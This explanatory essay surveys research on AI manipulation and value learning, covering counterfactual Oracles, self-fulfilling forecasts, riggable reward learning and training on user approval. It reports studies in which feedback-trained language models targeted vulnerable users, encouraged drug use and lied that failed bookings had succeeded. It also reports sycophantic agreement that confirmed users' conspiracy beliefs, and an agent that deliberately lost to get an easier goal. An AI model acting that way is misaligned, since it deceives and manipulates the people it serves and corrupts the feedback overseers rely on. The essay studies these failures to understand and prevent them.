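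The Oracle gets zero reward whenever someone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by writing an answer that would persuade people to release it. It maximizes its expected reward by reporting 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an Oracle, a small neural network, in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 0.7 times what it would have been otherwise, plus 0.6 times the prediction. For example, if a company would otherwise earn 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. During training, the Oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read.

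An Oracle scored on answers that people read would give a different number. Its prediction x would have to come true after people read it, so x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. This prediction is accurate, but it also raises the company's profit by 75% compared with giving no prediction.

The counterfactual design removes the Oracle's motive to steer people, but its answers still influence them. Reading the number 6 still adds 1.8 to the company's profit, and whoever chooses the question decides which company benefits. A prediction can also be useful without coming true, as when the Oracle predicts that a flood will kill 100 people and they all leave in time because of the warning.

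The design limits what people can ask. The automatic system must be able to score the answer without anyone tampering with it. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. People also mustn't put the same question to a second Oracle after the first one's answer has been hidden, because the first Oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

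This Oracle has one advantage over the system that chooses opponents in the game. That system has to predict how a kind of player it has never observed would behave, whereas the Oracle's designers actually hide some answers and observe what follows. They also decide at random whether to hide an answer, so that decision isn't correlated with anything the Oracle does. Armstrong and Gorman note that one of Armstrong's earlier indifference designs avoided the correlation problem in the same way, by using a random future event.

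Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth Oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe, such as yes and no. People read its answers before it receives its reward, so it could still make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The company has only one self-fulfilling profit forecast, but some questions have several. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an Oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the Oracle says 10%, they become discouraged and 10% becomes correct. If it says 90%, they work harder and invest more, and 90% becomes correct. An answer of 80% would also make itself correct, though precariously. Rewarding the Oracle for accuracy doesn't determine which of these answers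 it gives, so the Oracle could in effect decide the founder's future. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most research on scoring rules avoids this problem by assuming that forecasts don't affect the events they predict.

The problem matters for Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that predicts without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledged that even a purely predictive AI might be free to choose between self-fulfilling prophecies. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that a predictor that ignores its own effect will make systematic errors, like the Oracle whose answer was 6, but one that takes its effect into account may have an incentive to make its predictions come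 true.

They suggest asking the AI what would happen if it gave a particular answer, then repeating the question for different answers. For the company, an answer of 6 leads to 7.8 and an answer of 10.5 leads to 10.5. The AI only has to predict each result, not choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

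In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use separate code, with explicit rules that people can audit, to choose which answer people see. The code may, for instance, prefer the self-fulfilling answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm, and it can withhold an answer that looks too dangerous. The predictor forecasts its own influence, but training never rewards it for what its answers cause. This is very close to the indifference Armstrong wanted.

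Bengio and colleagues also proved that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective. The second is the most by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, since serious harm would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and nothing in training rewards them. But the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of it. It also doesn't cover an honest answer that sways one reader, because such an answer involves no error.

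Heitzig thinks the influence doesn't need fixing, since people consult an Oracle in order to be moved by what it says. He also objects to counterfactual answers, because someone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes. This objection matters more for the founder, who wants to know her actual chances, than for the flood, where people want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

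His remedy is to have the Oracle report a range set by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice about what to report. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome with no information to the self-fulfilling value people would reach from there. For the company, this would be about 6 to 10.5, if readers react to a range as they would to some number within it.

The Oracle no longer chooses between prophecies, but its designers still have to choose a rule, and their choice can affect whether the founder's startup succeeds. In Heitzig's worked version, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the Oracle gives no information. His basic rule then produces an answer that includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because expectations that start at 40% drift downwards. A more even-handed rule gives a range from 10% to 90%, and announcing that range would make the actual chance about 41%.

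### Explaining without steering

An AI can more easily be indifferent to how it sways us when it predicts than when it explains. Byrnes thinks such indifference has a lot of merit and fits our intuitions about manipulation fairly well. He rejects it because he wants advanced AI to discover important things and explain them to us, and he doubts that the kind of brain-like AI he studies could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. A good explainer notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a better way to put things, which means choosing words for their effect on the listener's mind.

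The counterfactual Oracle, for example, earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to be clear. This matters a great deal if the answer is an argument that people have to follow, though hardly at all if it is a number.

Byrnes anticipates the suggestion that the AI should care about what people understand and be indifferent only to what they then decide, but says that beliefs and desires are entangled. The mace example shows how this could defeat the design. The system was allowed to consider what the player knew but had to ignore any change in what the player preferred, and it could go wrong because the two always changed together. Good explanations often change both as well. Someone who understands the risks of an operation may no longer want it, and an AI that has only seen understanding and preferences change together may not learn to aim for one without the other.

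## What follows for AI that learns what people want?

An AI that learns people's values has to rely on what they say and do, and it can influence both. It should therefore avoid manipulating people while it learns. But if nobody can define manipulation without a theory of human values, as Armstrong suspected, the AI won't have that definition while it is still learning those values.

This circularity is less of a problem if the definition requires only some of our values, as Armstrong thought, because designers could supply those and let the AI learn the rest. They might not have to supply any if the AI could work out what people want just by watching them.

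### Watching people is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't work out what an irrational person wants just by looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

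Suppose Petrov eats porridge every morning. He may like porridge and be good at getting what he likes. He may hate it and be perfectly bad at getting what he likes. Or he may want nothing and eat porridge by reflex. More observation won't tell us which is true, because all three explanations would fit even if we knew what Petrov would do in every possible situation.

An AI can't reliably learn what people want by choosing the simplest theory that fits their behaviour, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any account of Petrov has to contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and "he wants nothing and does this by reflex" adds almost nothing to that. A realistic account adds a lot, such as the exact strength of each of his biases.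 Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the realistic account is more complex, since nobody has written down such an account of anyone. But they also prove that reversing both a person's wants and the way they pursue them produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple. An AI that relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that people want the opposite of what they do want.

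People do infer each other's wants, and they often agree about what those wants are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and that an AI would need some of them too. Knowing how somebody reached a decision could also help. If Alice calls a bet at poker, she may expect to win, or she may expect to lose and want to flatter her opponent. Her reasoning would distinguish these cases, even though her action is the same. But to use this method on a brain, we would have to know what its parts represent.

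The same problem makes manipulation hard to identify. An advertisement may lead someone to buy a product by telling them about something they wanted or by overriding what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. Nobody can apply this test without first assuming what the person wants.

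The test also has an acknowledged flaw. It counts an AI as overriding a person if the AI fails to make them perfectly rational, because they could have done better. An AI that served a person's true wants as well as possible would take control away from them whenever they were irrational, and the mathematics does not represent their interest in deciding for themselves.

### The child who asks a parent

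An AI that asks people what they want may be able to choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. In the comments on *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Armstrong cited a paper on this problem, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), about an AI that learns its goal while already acting on it.

Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and lets a parent decide. The first parent to answer settles the question. Success is easier in banking, so the child will earn a reward of 10 with the goal of being a banker but only 1 with the goal of being a doctor. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say:

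- If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing a parent. The learning process is riggable, which means that the learner can shift its expected result.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the result depends on whom the child asks and not just on facts outside the child's control.
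- If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one simply reveals a fact. The process is uninfluenceable.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap its goal, so that it wants the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

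Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small simulated world. The agent starts one square from some money and one square from a stethoscope. The father is one square away and the mother two. An agent with the banker's goal earns 10 for taking the money, one with the doctor's goal earns 1 for taking the stethoscope, and every move subtracts 0.1 from its reward. If the agent asks neither parent, it gives each goal a weight of one half.

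The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. They compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent asked her. In the table, the nominal score uses the goal the ordinary agent ends up with, and the true score uses the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Nominal score | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
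|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

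In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but it doesn't have the banker's goal until she says it, so it wastes four moves checking. In the second case, it avoids asking because the answer would give it a goal that yields little reward. In the third, it can't bias the result, so it asks the nearer parent. But the father disagrees with the mother half the time, and then the agent pursues the wrong goal.

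A theorem in the paper shows that a riggable process can lead an AI to sacrifice reward with certainty, which means following one plan when another was sure to be better for every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point in either career. A child who knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

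An AI that acts optimally under an unriggable process never does this. The theorem states that for any riggable process, some reassignment of the goals the process can lead to would make the AI do it. This doesn't mean that every riggable process already has this fault.

### The goal in the envelope

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying it to something the AI can't affect. Suppose they tell an AI to pursue whatever goal somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can rig this by writing the goal itself. It couldn't rig the process if it were told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote an hour ago, or the goal that somebody would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the AI on. In the last case, it could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from the note about what the person would have written. The counterfactual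 Oracle, whose reward depends only on answers that nobody reads, uses the same idea.

This offers a way around the circle, because it removes the AI's reason to influence people's answers without anyone having to define manipulation. But the AI has to work out what someone would have written, and it may get that wrong. Designers also have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

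The biggest drawback is that people can't safely change their minds. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Preventing rigging therefore conflicts with corrigibility, because if people can correct an AI's goal, the AI can talk them into a different correction. The envelope also excludes anything a person comes to want after a helpful conversation with the AI.

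### Which version of Bob should the AI serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers how an AI should treat such changes. In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100.

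Suppose the AI maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives in each round. Three rounds of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. The AI therefore converts him if it plans three or more rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this to recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time.

If only Bob's final opinion counts, one round is enough, because the converted Bob looks back and rates his own conversion at 100. They liken RLHF to this, since people rate a chatbot's response after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgment. A model might therefore earn high ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because it treats each word or word fragment as a separate step that can change the rater's mind. If the whole response is one step, RLHF looks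 more like a system that plans only one step ahead.

Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it would also lock in whatever he wanted when the AI first learned about him. If he was already a conspiracy theorist by then, the AI would try to keep him one. The rule can also lead the AI to change people's preferences. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The AI would push him into poetry and keep him there because he originally wanted it.

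Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is that the AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI at all. This allows some influence. If someone can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of them agrees that staying stuck is worst, the AI may encourage either career. But it can do nothing for Bob, whose two versions disagree about everything.

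Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. They used small invented examples, which show that the rules can fail but not how often they would fail in practice. A rule outside these eight might do better.

The researchers, however, give a reason to doubt that any rule based on these ratings alone could work. Diana is tired and wants her AI trainer to leave her on the couch. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. They gave her the same ratings as Bob, so any rule that lets the AI nudge Diana also lets it convert Bob. Most people would want to treat the two cases differently. A fuller description could distinguish them, for example by recording whether the AI had told Bob anything false, but someone would still have to decide which facts matter.

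### Does training on approval teach manipulation?

In simulations, a language model trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that already had safety training and let it talk with users simulated by other language models. They then repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

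Some users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Others asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded.

This is less surprising given that the researchers had created users who rewarded bad behaviour. But the model also learned to manipulate when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such behaviour. It identified those users from clues about their personality and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, were no worse than before. Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually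 has no information about them.

Williams and colleagues tried remedies that only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking case, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

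Williams and colleagues did not test real users, but they point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. They expect better training methods to make this kind of manipulation more effective.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of the chatbot Claude by analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, they call a conversation disempowering if it gives someone false beliefs, or leads them to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers faced a version of the circle. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using a language model to rate each conversation from "none" to "severe".

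About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. The most common form of reality distortion was agreeing with what users already believed, which users often asked for. In some conversations, Claude confirmed people's suspicions that others were conspiring against them.

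In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will like and supplies the reward in RLHF. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. Training on approval could reinforce this behaviour, though neither finding shows that such training caused the conversations in the study. People who want agreement may give more thumbs-up when they get it.

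Asking people later would catch only some of the harm. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them. Like the converted Bob, they would probably have given the AI a good final rating.

### Acceptable help

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite their results. People help friends whose wants are changing, usually in ways their friends find acceptable, without a theory of which version of a friend to serve. We also make group decisions despite proofs that no method of combining different people's preferences is perfect. An AI might likewise give acceptable help even if nobody can define the best help.

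This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI must wait for a complete theory of values. But friends have advantages that an AI may lack. They share many assumptions about what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation can't supply those assumptions. Friends also aren't repeatedly retrained to maximise our approval. When the researchers blocked the booking model's lies, it learned a new way to please its users. Other imperfect standards of acceptable help may fail in the same way if developers train a model hard to satisfy them. The reply is therefore most convincing for an AI that does not learn by maximising its users' approval.

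Medicine offers a precedent. As Sharma and colleagues point out, doctors control access to drugs and shape how patients understand their illnesses, so they could easily override what patients want. The profession limits this danger through ethical training and respect for patients' autonomy, without first working out everything each patient values.

Similarly, in the researchers' own rating guide, an AI gets the best rating on value judgments if it helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. When a model applied the guide, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, but it suggests that people and models can roughly agree on which conversations are worrying without a full theory of human values.
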